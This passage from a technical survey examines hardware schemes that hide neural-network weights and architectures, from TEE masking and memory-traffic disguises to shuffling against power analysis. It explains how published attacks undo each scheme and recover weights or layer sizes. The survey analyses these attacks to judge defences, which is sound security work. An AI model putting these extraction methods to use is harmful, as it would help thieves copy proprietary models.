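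The argument also multiplies every matrix by the same scale factor to obtain whole numbers. This breaks the equation, because a product of two scaled matrices carries the factor twice while the other terms carry it once. Finally, LWE requires random public numbers and independent errors, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the secret weights. The designers had checked that the fine-tuning changes roughly followed a bell curve, but this check doesn't detect the dependence.

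A failed proof doesn't show that a scheme is weak, so Liu and colleagues looked for a weakness in ArrowCloak itself and found one in the shared vector v. Suppose v is (1, 1), a column is (4, 1), and the mask adds five times v, giving (9, 6). The difference between the entries stays 3 whatever multiple of v the mask adds. In a column of 768 numbers, the mask likewise changes one direction and leaves the other 767 dimensions unchanged.

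The attacker doesn't know v, but every column contains a multiple of it, so v dominates the variation across the disguised matrix. A standard decomposition of the matrix recovered v's direction to within 0.032 degrees in every layer tested. With that direction removed, the columns resemble their public originals again. A weaker mask would be harder to locate, but it would also rotate the columns less.

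The attack needed no queries to the protected model and no training data. It restored at least 99.92% of the columns to their correct positions on six combinations of model and task. The three recovered text and image classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The whole attack took 11.5 seconds for BERT. The fine-tuning changes in all 73 of BERT's layers had passed ArrowCloak's statistical checks.

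An obvious fix is to use more than one secret vector. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT using a task with two possible answers, so random guessing would agree with the original about half the time. The last column of the table shows the TEE's correction work as a share of the work it would do if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

| Rank of the additive mask | Columns placed correctly | Copy agrees with original | TEE's correction work |
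|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

By the time the mask made the copy useless, the TEE was doing as much arithmetic as if it had never involved the GPU.

### Noise drawn from a short list

Another kind of attack needs no public model. TransLinkGuard, a 2024 scheme, stores permuted weights on the GPU. It also hides the inputs, because an attacker who saw the TEE reorder an input could recover the permutation. The TEE adds a random vector m to the input a, the GPU returns (a + m)W, and the TEE subtracts mW. If m is uniformly random and new each time, and the arithmetic is exact and modular, m acts as a one-time pad.

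But computing mW for a new m takes as much work as computing aW. In practice the TEE would therefore prepare a short list of noise vectors m₁, …, m_K and their products with W, and form each new m as a random combination:

m = α₁m₁ + … + α_K·m_K, so that mW = α₁(m₁W) + … + α_K(m_K·W).

Saini, Jiang and Liu showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026) that this shortcut breaks the scheme. The coefficients are new each time, but every m lies in the same K-dimensional space, so after enough observations an attacker knows that space and can separate the noise from the data. This is a less obvious form of pad reuse, because no value of m need ever repeat. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take just over three hours.

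The same weakness undermines a check on the GPU's arithmetic. Soter and TSQP mix the real inputs with test inputs whose answers are already known. Both systems form their tests from a fixed list. Soter's list has ten entries, so all its tests lie in a ten-dimensional space, while real inputs generally don't. An attacker who can tell the tests from the real inputs can answer the tests correctly and falsify the other results. Slalom's check also reuses a secret vector, but it doesn't have this problem because the vector never leaves the TEE.

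*SpliTEE* (2026) avoids the reuse by preparing a large stock of noise vectors with their corrections and using each one only once. In LLaMA-3 8B, the correction for the last multiplication of each layer has 4,096 numbers. At four bytes each, these corrections take up 16 KB per layer, or half a megabyte per token across all layers, even if the TEE regenerates the noise from a short key instead of storing it. The TEE also has to do a full multiplication to compute each correction, though it can do this while the device is idle.

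### One formula for the whole family

Until September 2026, each attack in this series answered one kind of disguise, and designers could respond by combining several. Zhou and colleagues examined the combinations as a class. They showed that any sequence of column permutations, scalings, sparse additive masks and low-rank additive masks can be rewritten as

(W + S + L)·D·Π,

with one sparse mask S, one low-rank mask L, one scaling D and one permutation Π. The proof is short. Two permutations in a row make another permutation, and two scalings another scaling. A scaling and a permutation can change places if the factors move along with the columns. Reordering or rescaling a low-rank mask leaves it low-rank, and the same holds for sparse masks. Stacking more layers of disguise therefore never leads outside the formula, although each added mask may raise the rank or the number of changed weights.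 Seven published schemes fit it, including ArrowCloak.

They call this formula the "security boundary" of the family. The term means that the formula covers every scheme in the family, so an attack that works on the general case works on all of them. It does not imply a guarantee of security. Their attack, Collapse, works on the general case by using what all four operations leave intact. Permutations and scalings never mix columns, a sparse mask leaves most entries unchanged, and a low-rank mask leaves most dimensions unchanged.

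Across ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights, copies made from unprotected weights averaged 91.1% accuracy, while attackers without access to the weights reached 62.5%. Copies made with Collapse averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% against five published schemes and the full formula. One of the five was LoRO, which uses low-rank masks. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) had reported that stolen copies were 0.94 times as accurate as those of an attacker without the weights, but under Collapse the ratio was 1.45.

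The results also count against changing keys regularly, a precaution that several schemes take from encryption. Each change gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights. In two versions with different low-rank masks, the columns match wherever neither mask alters them, and Collapse used four versions to separate the masks from the weights. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing keys more often can make theft easier. With a cipher, encrypting the data again under a new key would not help the attacker, because each encryption hides the data completely.

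They also propose a stronger disguise, which mixes each column with another and each row with another. It reduced the average accuracy of stolen copies to 62.2%, roughly what an attacker without the weights achieves. They tested it only with the existing attack, which wasn't designed for mixed columns, and say they offer no formal guarantee, so it is in the same position as ArrowCloak was in 2025.

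### What a proof would need

The first requirement is to describe what the attacker already believes about the weights. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) shows how much depends on this. A user disguises two matrices, A and B, over a finite field with q elements by adding random masks R and S, each of rank at most r. The user then sends A + R and B + S to a server, which multiplies them.

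If A and B are completely random, low-rank masks provably limit what the server can learn. With q = 2 and r = 10, its chance of guessing a given bit of A rises from 50% to at most 50.05%, even with unlimited computing power. In general, its chance of guessing the answer to any yes-or-no question about the matrices rises by at most q⁻ʳ/2. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no other masks of the same rank, chosen independently of the data, can do much better by their measure of secrecy.

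Weights are not random, and the bound weakens with every bit that the attacker knows beforehand. It becomes

2^(Δ/2)·q⁻ʳ/2,

where Δ measures, in bits, how far the matrices are from completely random. Suppose the weights are bytes in a 512 by 512 matrix, q is 256, and a public model reveals the upper four bits of each weight. If everything else is random, Δ is about a million. The factor 2^(Δ/2) is then 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸, while the largest rank the theorem allows, 511, contributes only 2⁻⁴⁰⁸⁸. The bound says nothing useful unless the attacker's prior knowledge amounts to less than about a thirtieth of a bit per weight.

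They also show why this happens. Suppose the mask R is equally likely to be any matrix of rank at most r. An attacker who sees A + R can then rule out every candidate for A that differs from A + R by a matrix of rank greater than r, while the remaining candidates keep their relative probabilities. If the attacker's prior knowledge makes only one of the remaining candidates plausible, the mask does not hide A.

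The second requirement is that the mask cover every dimension, or that a named hardness assumption make a mask needing less computation indistinguishable from one that does. A new, uniformly random dense mask works like a one-time pad, but correcting for it takes as much computation as the original multiplication. LWE may offer a way to avoid this. A random low-rank product with small random errors added to every entry has the form of a set of LWE equations, so with suitable parameters it should be indistinguishable from a dense random matrix. The chip can still subtract the low-rank part with little computation, but the errors remain, so the result is only approximate. *MOSAIC*, a 2026 scheme by Chiang and colleagues, combines low-rank factors with additional noise. According to Cohen and colleagues, it is secure against attackers with limited computing power but gives approximate results.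 Unlike ArrowCloak's mask, a mask of this kind has noise in every direction.

The bound must also hold for repeated use. The theorems of Cohen and colleagues assume new masks for every multiplication and cover what the server learns from a single multiplication, but a neural network multiplies by the same weights in every run. If the chip sends W + R in one run and W + R′ in another, the server can subtract the two to get R − R′, a matrix of rank at most 2r that no longer contains the weights but reveals the directions of the masks. A designer can avoid this by disguising the weights only once, but then has to prove that the inputs, outputs and corrections reveal nothing across a million runs.

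*SLIP* (2024) splits the weights, keeping the most sensitive part of each matrix on a secure processor and giving the rest to a faster, exposed one. The paper describes this as the first practical protocol of its kind with provable security. A proof can show that the exchange between the two processors doesn't leak the protected part, but not how useful the exposed part is to a thief with a public model. Choosing what counts as sensitive also has the same difficulty as SEAL's ranking.

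*SLIM*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes existing schemes as either secure but slowed down by frequent exchanges with the TEE, or fast but insecure.

### A degraded copy as a deterrent

Designers can reply that their stated goal is to leave a thief no better off than someone who can only query the model, and that they never promised cryptographic secrecy. On this view, a copy that works badly is enough of a deterrent, since few people would bother to steal it.

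The goal is reasonable, but the usual tests use copies trained directly from the disguised weights, when they should use copies made after an attacker has removed the disguise. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, networks trained directly from the disguised weights reached about 40% accuracy on average, well below the 62.5% that a thief could get by starting from the public model, so all the schemes passed. Once the attack had removed the disguise, the copies' accuracy was within about one percentage point of that of unprotected ones.

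High-rank masks leave the attacker with a degraded copy of the model. At rank 256, the BERT copy agreed with the original 74% of the time, on a task where guessing gives about 50%, and the TEE did half of the protected work. But that attack used no training data. An attacker with a few hundred labelled examples could improve the copy, so 74% is a lower limit on the agreement an attacker can reach.

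The reply is more convincing for a model with no public ancestor. Liu and colleagues tried their attack on a fine-tuned GPT-2 using an unrelated public checkpoint of the same shape. The attack placed 0.09% of the columns correctly, and the copy was 51.83% accurate, about the same as guessing. Permutation therefore gives some protection against this attack to an owner who trains from scratch and publishes nothing related. But the attack on precomputed noise works without a public model, and in-memory flips leave nearly every weight's magnitude visible to anyone.

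To make a claim of deterrence testable, a designer would have to state how accurate a copy an attacker who knows the scheme could make by removing as much of the disguise as possible and retraining on a given amount of data. ArrowCloak's figure lasted about a year, which is short compared with the working life of a chip with the disguise built into its circuits.

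## Disguising a network's architecture in memory traffic

An attacker on the memory bus can see the address, time and type of every request an accelerator makes. Encrypting or permuting the stored weights does not change which requests it makes. The requests are often enough to work out the network's architecture, meaning the number, types and sizes of its layers. An attacker can use the architecture to train a similar network without having to design one, or to craft inputs that fool the original. Designers have tried to hide the architecture by adding requests, reordering them or changing the layers.

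### From requests to layer sizes

Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *NeuroPlug*, sort the clues in memory traffic into four kinds. The volume of data a layer reads and writes depends on the sizes of its input and output. How often the chip reads the same byte depends on the number of output channels. The number of bytes transferred between writing a value and reading it back grows with the size of the layer. The time between requests depends on the amount of arithmetic.

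Take the first layer of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, and suppose that each value takes one byte. The attacker supplies images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The chip reads 1,728 bytes from a region that it never writes to, so these are the weights. It also writes 3,211,264 bytes that it later reads back, so these are the layer's output. If the layer has K filters of r by r, and each output channel is p by p, then

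3·r²·K = 1,728 and p²·K = 3,211,264.

The only whole-number solution with an output no larger than the image is 64 filters of 3 by 3, with p = 224. The attacker now knows that the next layer has 64 input channels and can repeat the calculation there.

Some accelerators store only the non-zero values, so the volume of memory traffic no longer equals the size of the layer. The HuffDuff attack gets around this by sending inputs that are zero except for a single 1. A filter five values wide turns that 1 into five non-zero outputs, or only three if the 1 is at the edge. As the attacker moves the 1 inwards, the traffic stops growing at the third position, which reveals the filter's width. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023) report in *SparseLock* that HuffDuff leaves only about 40 to 70 candidate architectures for VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

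On GPUs, attackers often let a neural network interpret the traces. They run thousands of random networks on an identical device, record the time, memory traffic and cache use of each operation, and train a model to translate such a trace into a sequence of layers. The usual measure of success is the layer error rate (LER):

LER = (insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the guess) / (number of layers in the true network).

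An LER of 0 means that the attacker has the exact sequence.

### Adding traffic and layers

A 2019 defence by Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava shuffles memory addresses and adds dummy accesses. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that an attacker can recognise the dummy writes because the next layer never reads them. In a scaled-down first layer of VGG-16, this difference separated 784 dummy writes from 1,568 real ones. Shuffling changes the order of the requests, but not how often the chip reads each value or the average distance between writes and reads.

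*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) instead changes the network in ways that leave its outputs the same. Its eight kinds of change include widening a layer with duplicate channels, splitting a layer in two, adding a branch whose weights are all zero, and inserting an identity layer that passes its input on unchanged. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates, searches for the combination of changes that maximises a trained attack model's errors within a limit on running time. For ResNet-18, the attack model's guess was 44 edits away from the true architecture, an LER of 2.44, while the network ran 2% slower. One layer with 64 input and 128 output channels appeared to have 207 and 93.

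DNNCloak, a 2022 design, combines dummy accesses with on-chip buffering, weight compression and partial encryption. It splits layers and makes each part read and rewrite the output of the part before, so that the chip actually uses the dummy data. Shrivastava and Sarangi object that an attacker can look for addresses whose contents stay the same after a write. This attack works if writing the same value twice produces the same encrypted bytes. Counter-mode encryption with a new version number for each write would prevent the attack, because the pad changes every time. It is harder to answer their other objection, which is that the size of the on-chip buffer is built into the hardware, so an attacker who knows the design can allow for it.

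A disguise can also look different from the original and still be useful to the thief. *ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) gives the example of a network with 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. A disguise chosen only for its difference from the original could be trained to 93.02%, giving the thief a better network than the owner's. ObfuNAS therefore searches for the disguise that has the lowest accuracy after training. This lowered the thief's accuracy by up to 2.6% and added 14% to the arithmetic the owner's network needs. The threat model assumes that the thief trains the disguised architecture exactly as extracted. A thief who also tried versions with a layer or branch removed might well recover such a small loss.

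### Learning to undo the disguise

*NeurObfuscator* tests its tool against attackers who read the trace correctly but take the disguised network for the real one. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker also has a copy of the tool, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The attacker uses it to disguise many random networks, then trains a model of the type used for machine translation to turn the disguised layer sequences back into the originals.

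The average LER fell from 0.62 to 0.20 on 200 random networks that the model had not seen, and from 0.64 to 0.31 on four standard image classifiers. A VGG-11 rebuilt from the recovered architecture trained to within 1.4% of the original's accuracy. These results assume that the attacker has already recovered every layer's dimensions correctly.

Ahmadi and colleagues also used the recovered architecture to craft inputs that fool the original VGG-11. These worked up to 75% of the time, compared with 0.3% for inputs crafted with the disguised architecture. But inputs crafted with ResNet-34, a public network, worked 88% of the time. Even a perfect disguise would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker did not need to know the architecture.

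NeuroUnlock also proposes a defence, ReDLock, which removes the pattern that the translation model learns. For each layer, ReDLock applies each of three kinds of change with probability one half. It produces 20 disguised versions this way and keeps the one with the highest LER. After the NeuroUnlock attack, the average LER on random networks was still 0.6, but the disguised networks took twice as long to run.

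*DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm to try to make all layers look alike. The algorithm minimises the standard deviation of the layers' running times and memory traffic, so the search doesn't depend on any particular attack. In one ResNet-20, the standard deviation of the running times fell by 32%, which leaves large differences between layers. Among 700 random networks, the LER ranged from 0.3 to 3.5, so some remained fairly easy to recover.

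| Defence, on four standard networks | Running time | LER before NeuroUnlock | LER after NeuroUnlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.05 | – |
| NeurObfuscator | 1.37× | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ReDLock | 2× | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DNN-Alias | limit of 1.2× or 1.6× | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Ahmadi and colleagues do not say whether they retrained NeuroUnlock on networks disguised by DNN-Alias. If they didn't, the 0.9 comes from testing against an attack trained for a different defence. Each defence in the table did well against the attacks its designers knew, but the first defence's LER fell by half within a year.

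The LER is a poor measure of security. Both papers treat a value of about 1 or more as safe. Suppose a tool replaces every layer with three layers that do the same job. An 18-layer network then looks like one with 54 layers, and the LER is 36/18 = 2. But an attacker who knows the rule can recover the original number of layers by dividing by three. A high LER shows that one attacker guessed badly, but it doesn't measure how well another could guess from the same trace.

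### Oblivious RAM

Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky set a much stricter standard in 1996. Their oblivious RAM hides everything about a program's memory requests except how many there are. A scheme is oblivious if, for any two sequences of program requests of the same length, no efficient observer without the key can tell from the requests on the bus which sequence the program made, with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. This is a version of the game for telling architectures apart, with the number of requests as the permitted leakage.

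In Path ORAM, a later design, the memory is a binary tree of small buckets, and the chip secretly assigns each block of data to a random leaf. To read or write a block, the chip takes these steps:

1. It fetches every bucket on the path from the root to the block's leaf.
2. It assigns the block to a new random leaf.
3. It encrypts the whole path again and writes it back.

An observer sees the chip read and rewrite one random path after another, whatever the program is doing. With a million blocks, a path has about 20 buckets of four blocks each, so reading and rewriting it takes about 160 block transfers per request. Chips can reduce this number by keeping the top of the tree in on-chip memory. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, oblivious RAM increases running time about tenfold.

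Oblivious RAM adds heavy overhead to an accelerator and still does not fully disguise the network. It would hide the layer boundaries and make weights look like any other data, but a network that makes ten times as many requests as another would still do so, and the total helps to identify it. The owner would also have to pad the total to a common figure and issue requests at a constant rate. If several networks all follow one fixed schedule of requests, however, their addresses are identical and do not need to be randomised. Oblivious RAM is most useful for programs whose addresses depend on secret data, and most accelerators avoid such addresses.

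### Measuring what a partial disguise leaks

Making all networks look the same may cost too much, so a designer may want to hide only part of the difference and state how much remains visible. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a measure for this, called maximal leakage. If x is the secret architecture and y is what the attacker observes, the leakage in bits is

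L = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x).

L is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over all possible observations, where each term is the probability of that observation under the architecture most likely to produce it. Whatever the attacker wants to guess about the architecture, the observation multiplies their chance of success by at most 2ᴸ. Issa and colleagues prove that this bound still holds if the attacker may guess several times or needs only an approximate answer.

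Suppose an owner uses one of eight equally likely architectures, which produce 1, 2, 3, up to 8 megabytes of traffic respectively. Each volume identifies one architecture, so the sum has eight terms of 1 and L is 3 bits. Observing the volume raises the attacker's chance of guessing the architecture from 1/8 to 1. If the chip adds dummy traffic to bring the four smaller networks up to 4 megabytes and the others up to 8, only two volumes are possible. L falls to 1 bit, and the attacker's chance falls to 1/4.

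| Volumes after padding (megabytes) | Average extra traffic | Maximal leakage | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0% | 3 bits | 1 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 11% | 2 bits | 1/2 |
| 4, 8 | 33% | 1 bit | 1/4 |
| 8 | 78% | 0 bits | 1/8 |

Calculating L requires no assumption about how likely each architecture is, but the attacker's final chance of guessing the right one depends on those probabilities. If the attacker already knows that the owner uses either the smallest or the largest network, with equal probability, one bit of leakage is enough to identify which. A claim about a disguise should therefore state both the leakage and the public prior.

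Many papers use mutual information instead, which measures how much an observation reduces the attacker's uncertainty on average. Issa and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith to show how this average can mislead. One channel reveals a 128-bit secret completely in one case out of eight and almost nothing otherwise, while another always reveals the first 17 bits. The first channel looks slightly safer because its mutual information is about 16.2 bits, compared with 17 for the second. But an attacker can guess the whole secret with a probability of at least 1/8 through the first channel and only 2⁻¹¹¹ through the second. Maximal leakage ranks the channels correctly, at about 125 bits for the first and 17 for the second.

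### Random noise and fixed padding

Suppose that the chip in the example adds a random amount of dummy traffic in each run, between 0 and 7 whole megabytes, all equally likely. This adds 3.5 megabytes on average, as much as padding every network to 8 megabytes. There are now 15 possible volumes, from 1 to 15 megabytes, and each has a probability of at most 1/8 under any architecture. One run leaks log₂(15/8), or about 0.9 bits, while padding to 8 megabytes leaks nothing.

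If the amount of dummy traffic varies between runs, the attacker can run the network many times and note the smallest volume. After 35 runs, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one run had no dummy traffic, in which case the smallest volume identifies the network. With fixed padding, every run looks the same, so further runs reveal nothing new.

Padding has to bring different networks to the same total traffic. Adding the same amount to every network is useless, because an attacker who knows the amount can subtract it. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe a disguise whose dummy traffic averages 22,400. The attacker averages many runs to remove the random variation, then subtracts 22,400, which is built into the hardware.

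Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020), in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, prove that for any limit on maximal leakage, the defence with the lowest overhead is either a deterministic rule, which always maps the same true value to the same observed value, or a mixture of two such rules. The proof assumes that the defence can only raise the observed value, as with dummy traffic or added delay, and that raising it further never reduces the overhead. Minimising mutual information instead generally leads designers to use random noise.

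The theorem assumes a passive attacker, who doesn't influence the secret or the traffic, and a defence that treats each observation separately. The second assumption matters for mixtures of rules, because a network's architecture stays the same from run to run. Suppose the chip pads to 4 or 8 megabytes on some runs and to 6 or 8 on others. Each rule alone leaks 1 bit, but an attacker who sees runs under both rules can sort the networks into three groups (up to 4, 5 to 6, and 7 to 8), which reveals 1.6 bits. An owner should therefore use the same rule for every run.

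Wu and colleagues tried the method on internet calls, where the sizes of encrypted packets can reveal what people say. The speech encoder they used produces 151 packet sizes, which amounts to 7.2 bits per packet. With 20% padding, the best rule reduced this to 1.8 bits.

### Metior and the measurement of complex defences

In the eight-network example, the probabilities follow from the rule. In a real chip they depend on caches, memory controllers and other programs. Deutsch, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Metior*, offer a procedure for such cases:

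1. List the possible secrets. For a neural network these might be the numbers of layers from 1 to 16, or three possible sizes for one layer.
2. For each secret, describe the pattern of memory requests that the program makes.
3. For each pattern and each strategy of the attacker, find the probability of every observation, by a formula or by repeated simulation of the defence.
4. Calculate the maximal leakage from these probabilities.

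Unlike Wu and colleagues, they include active attackers, who make their own requests and watch for delays. This matters when the attacker and victim share a processor. An attacker who only listens on the bus is a simpler case.

In a small example from the paper, a program touches one cache line or two, depending on a secret bit. With the usual replacement rule, an attacker who fills and then checks a four-line cache learns the bit every time. Random replacement reduces what the attacker learns, but the reduction is smaller if the program touches one line or four instead of one or two. The same defence can therefore leak different amounts for different programs, so a leakage figure measured on two similar networks does not apply to two very different ones.

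The case studies cover two randomised caches and Camouflage, which reshapes the timing of memory requests. The procedure would also work for NeurObfuscator or ReDLock, but the result would hold only for the listed architectures and the simulated attack strategies. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to estimate the probabilities grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the least likely secret. They recommend designing defences that are easy to analyse.

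Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025), in *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, use statistical model checking to address the uncertainty of simulation. The method repeats a simulation until the results support or reject a statement, such as "this attack succeeds in under 1% of runs", at a chosen level of confidence. They apply it to processors without simplifying the design. The statement still concerns only one attack, but readers know how far to trust the measured rate.

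### SparseLock and NeuroPlug

SparseLock and NeuroPlug try harder than the earlier disguises to back their claims with statistics. SparseLock compresses each tile, packs the tiles into 60-kilobyte bins and encrypts them. The chip always reads or writes a whole bin, which hides small differences in volume. In simulation, compression alone made the chip 2.5 times as fast and SparseLock made it 1.7 times as fast, so the disguise removed about half of compression's speed gain.

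The first argument for its security is that inverse bin packing is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for solving every case. Shrivastava and Sarangi relate this problem to guessing what the bins contain. But as with ArrowCloak, the hardness of the general problem doesn't show that the cases this chip produces are hard. The attacker also doesn't need to solve the problem, because they can estimate a layer's size by counting the bins and guessing how well the data compresses.

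The second argument rests on randomness tests of 2,048 traces recorded during the HuffDuff attack. On the runs test, the traces scored 0.365, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so there was no evidence of a pattern. But a sequence can pass such tests and still reveal the secret. For example, a chip could use the number of layers as the starting value of a good, publicly known random number generator and send out the generator's output. That output would look random, but an attacker could identify the number of layers by trying each possible starting value.

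The designers also tried the HuffDuff attack, and it failed, which is useful evidence about that attack. The tests do not cover an adaptive attacker, who might choose inputs that fill a bin almost exactly, so that one more non-zero value pushes a tile into the next bin.

The defences look less effective when measured by mutual information. The mutual information between total traffic and the hidden layer parameters was 0.898 with NeurObfuscator, 0.846 with DNNCloak and 0.749 with SparseLock. NeuroPlug later reached 0.436, and a purely random source scored 0.234. A random source is unrelated to the network, so its true value is zero and the 0.234 must be estimation error. With an error that large, the gap between DNNCloak and SparseLock is little evidence of a real difference.

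NeuroPlug keeps the bins, makes every bin take the same time to process, and adds secret noise. Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that earlier defences show the attacker Y = X + N, where X is the true traffic and N is noise that the attacker can average out. By their account, at most 60,000 runs are enough to break any of them. NeuroPlug shows

Y = C·X + N,

where C is the factor by which compression shrinks the data. They accept that the attacker may remove the random part of N. What remains is a secret constant, which belongs to the key, and the unknown C. Repeated runs don't average C out, because it depends on the network's own data and the attacker has no formula for it.

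The protection is measured against an attacker who knows how well nine public networks compress. The attacker ranks the possible sizes of each layer from most to least likely, and the rank of the true size is the number of guesses needed to find it. Multiplying the ranks for all layers gives about 10⁷⁰ for VGG-16, compared with 10²⁶ for the same noise without compression. This measure is better than counting all conceivable networks because it accounts for what the attacker knows from public networks.

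The multiplication assumes that the attacker has to guess each layer independently and can check a guess only by training the complete network. Real architectures are much more regular. In VGG-16, for example, the number of channels doubles from block to block until it reaches 512, and every filter is 3 by 3. An attacker with a list of a million plausible architectures needs at most a million guesses, or 20 bits, and can use the trace to try the most likely ones first. The figure of 10⁷⁰, or 233 bits, applies to an attacker who ignores what designers usually build. The count of possible permutations for disguised weights was also a poor measure of the work an attacker needs to do.

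In another test, the nine best networks that an attacker could reconstruct reached only 10% to 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 90% in the same paper. An attacker who wants accuracy would do better to ignore the traffic and use a public architecture, so this test doesn't measure what NeuroPlug protects.

Neither paper calculates the maximal leakage, but fixed-size bins make it easy to find an upper limit. The first output of VGG-16 would fill 54 bins without compression. If each of 16 layers takes between 1 and 54 bins and the attacker can see where layers end, the counts leak at most 16 × log₂ 54, or about 92 bits. Only about 20 bits are needed to identify one architecture among a million, so this limit doesn't guarantee that the architecture stays hidden.

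Padding the whole run puts a much lower limit on what an attacker can learn. Suppose the owner defines four fixed schedules of memory requests and makes every network follow the smallest one it fits. The attacker can then learn only which schedule the chip used, which is at most 2 bits, however many runs they record. This limit holds only if the encryption hides whether values repeat, the timing is fixed, and the chip doesn't compress data or skip work in ways that change the traffic from input to input. The extra traffic for each network is its schedule's traffic minus its own, which the owner can calculate before building anything.

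## Shuffling the order of operations against power measurement

Encryption and padding protect memory traffic, but the multipliers inside the accelerator have to work on the real weights, which an attacker may recover by measuring the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. Shuffling the order of the multiplications in every run is a countermeasure that adds little overhead. The number of runs an attacker has to measure grows far more slowly than the number of possible orders, which is huge even for a small layer and which designers often use to judge the defence's strength.

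### Correlation power analysis

In the Hamming-weight model, power rises with the number of one bits, so a guess at a weight leads to a prediction that the attacker can compare with measurements. Correlation power analysis (CPA) does this in five steps:

1. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records a trace for each run.
2. From each trace, the attacker cuts out the moment at which the chip multiplies the target weight by its input.
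3. For every candidate weight and every run, the attacker computes the product and counts its one bits.
4. For every candidate, the attacker calculates the correlation between these counts and the measured power.
5. The candidate with the highest correlation is the attacker's answer.

If hᵢ is the predicted count in run i, tᵢ is the measured power, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages, the correlation is

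ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² ).

Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the inputs in four runs are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The products 3, 9, 15 and 21 contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones in binary. If the measured power is 2.1, 1.9, 4.2 and 3.0 units, candidate 3 has a correlation of 0.996. For candidate 5, the products contain 2, 4, 3 and 3 ones, and the correlation is −0.08.

Real traces contain much more noise, so a wrong candidate can score well by chance. With N traces, the correlation of a wrong candidate typically lies within about 1/√N of zero. The right candidate stands out once its correlation ρ is several times larger than 1/√N, so the number of traces needed grows as 1/ρ².

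*BLACKJACK* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) carried out this attack on a small ARM processor running a network with 32 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 5 outputs. A hundred traces were enough to recover every weight exactly. The number of traces needed didn't depend on the number of weights, because the attacker can reuse the same traces for each weight. Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights, they can compute its outputs and use them as the known inputs to the second layer.

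### BlackJack and 64 factorial

CPA requires the target multiplication to happen at the same moment in every trace, and shuffling prevents this. BlackJack is a small circuit that Ganesan and colleagues designed to supply the processor's loop counters in random order. It adds 2.46% to the chip's area, 3.28% to its power and, on average across seven test programs, 0.56% to the running time. Shuffling in software slowed the same programs by 101% on average.

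Ganesan and colleagues base their security claim on the number of possible orders. They reason that an attacker would have to account for every one, so attacking a neuron with 64 weights would require about 64! traces, or 1.3 × 10⁸⁹. At 1,000 traces a second, collecting them would take 4 × 10⁷⁸ years.

An attacker can recover the weights without learning the order. If the chip does n multiplications in random order, the target multiplication falls at a given moment in the trace in one run out of n, on average. In the other runs, the chip is multiplying other weights and inputs at that moment, and these are unrelated to the attacker's prediction. Over many runs, the covariance between prediction and power falls to 1/n of its unshuffled value, while the variance of the power stays about the same. The correlation therefore falls from ρ to ρ/n, and the attack needs n² times as many traces.

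Adding up the power at all n positions in each trace works better. The sum includes the target multiplication wherever it took place, along with n − 1 unrelated ones, which make the variance about n times as large. The correlation therefore falls only to ρ/√n, and the attack takes n times as many traces. *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks* (Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues, 2012) describes both reductions as standard results for ciphers. The attacker also learns which weight is which, because each prediction uses the input that belongs to one particular weight.

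Starting from 100 traces without shuffling, the three ways of counting give very different results:

| Weights in random order | Traces by counting orders | Traces using one position | Traces using the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10¹³ | 25,600 | 1,600 |
| 64 | 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ | 409,600 | 6,400 |
| 768 | about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ | 59 million | 76,800 |

At 1,000 traces a second, the single-position attack takes about seven minutes to succeed against 64 weights, and the attack using the sum takes six seconds. An attack that needed 64! traces would correspond to a security level of 296 bits, but these statistical attacks correspond to 19 and 13 bits.

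These estimates assume that all the multiplications leak about equally, that their inputs vary independently, and that the product affects the power. They also assume that the attacker can see where the block of multiplications begins and ends. The baseline is approximate too, since 30 traces were enough in another of BlackJack's tests, and the 1/ρ² rule is less accurate when the correlation is high. The results could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but they differ from the factorial by more than 80 orders of magnitude.

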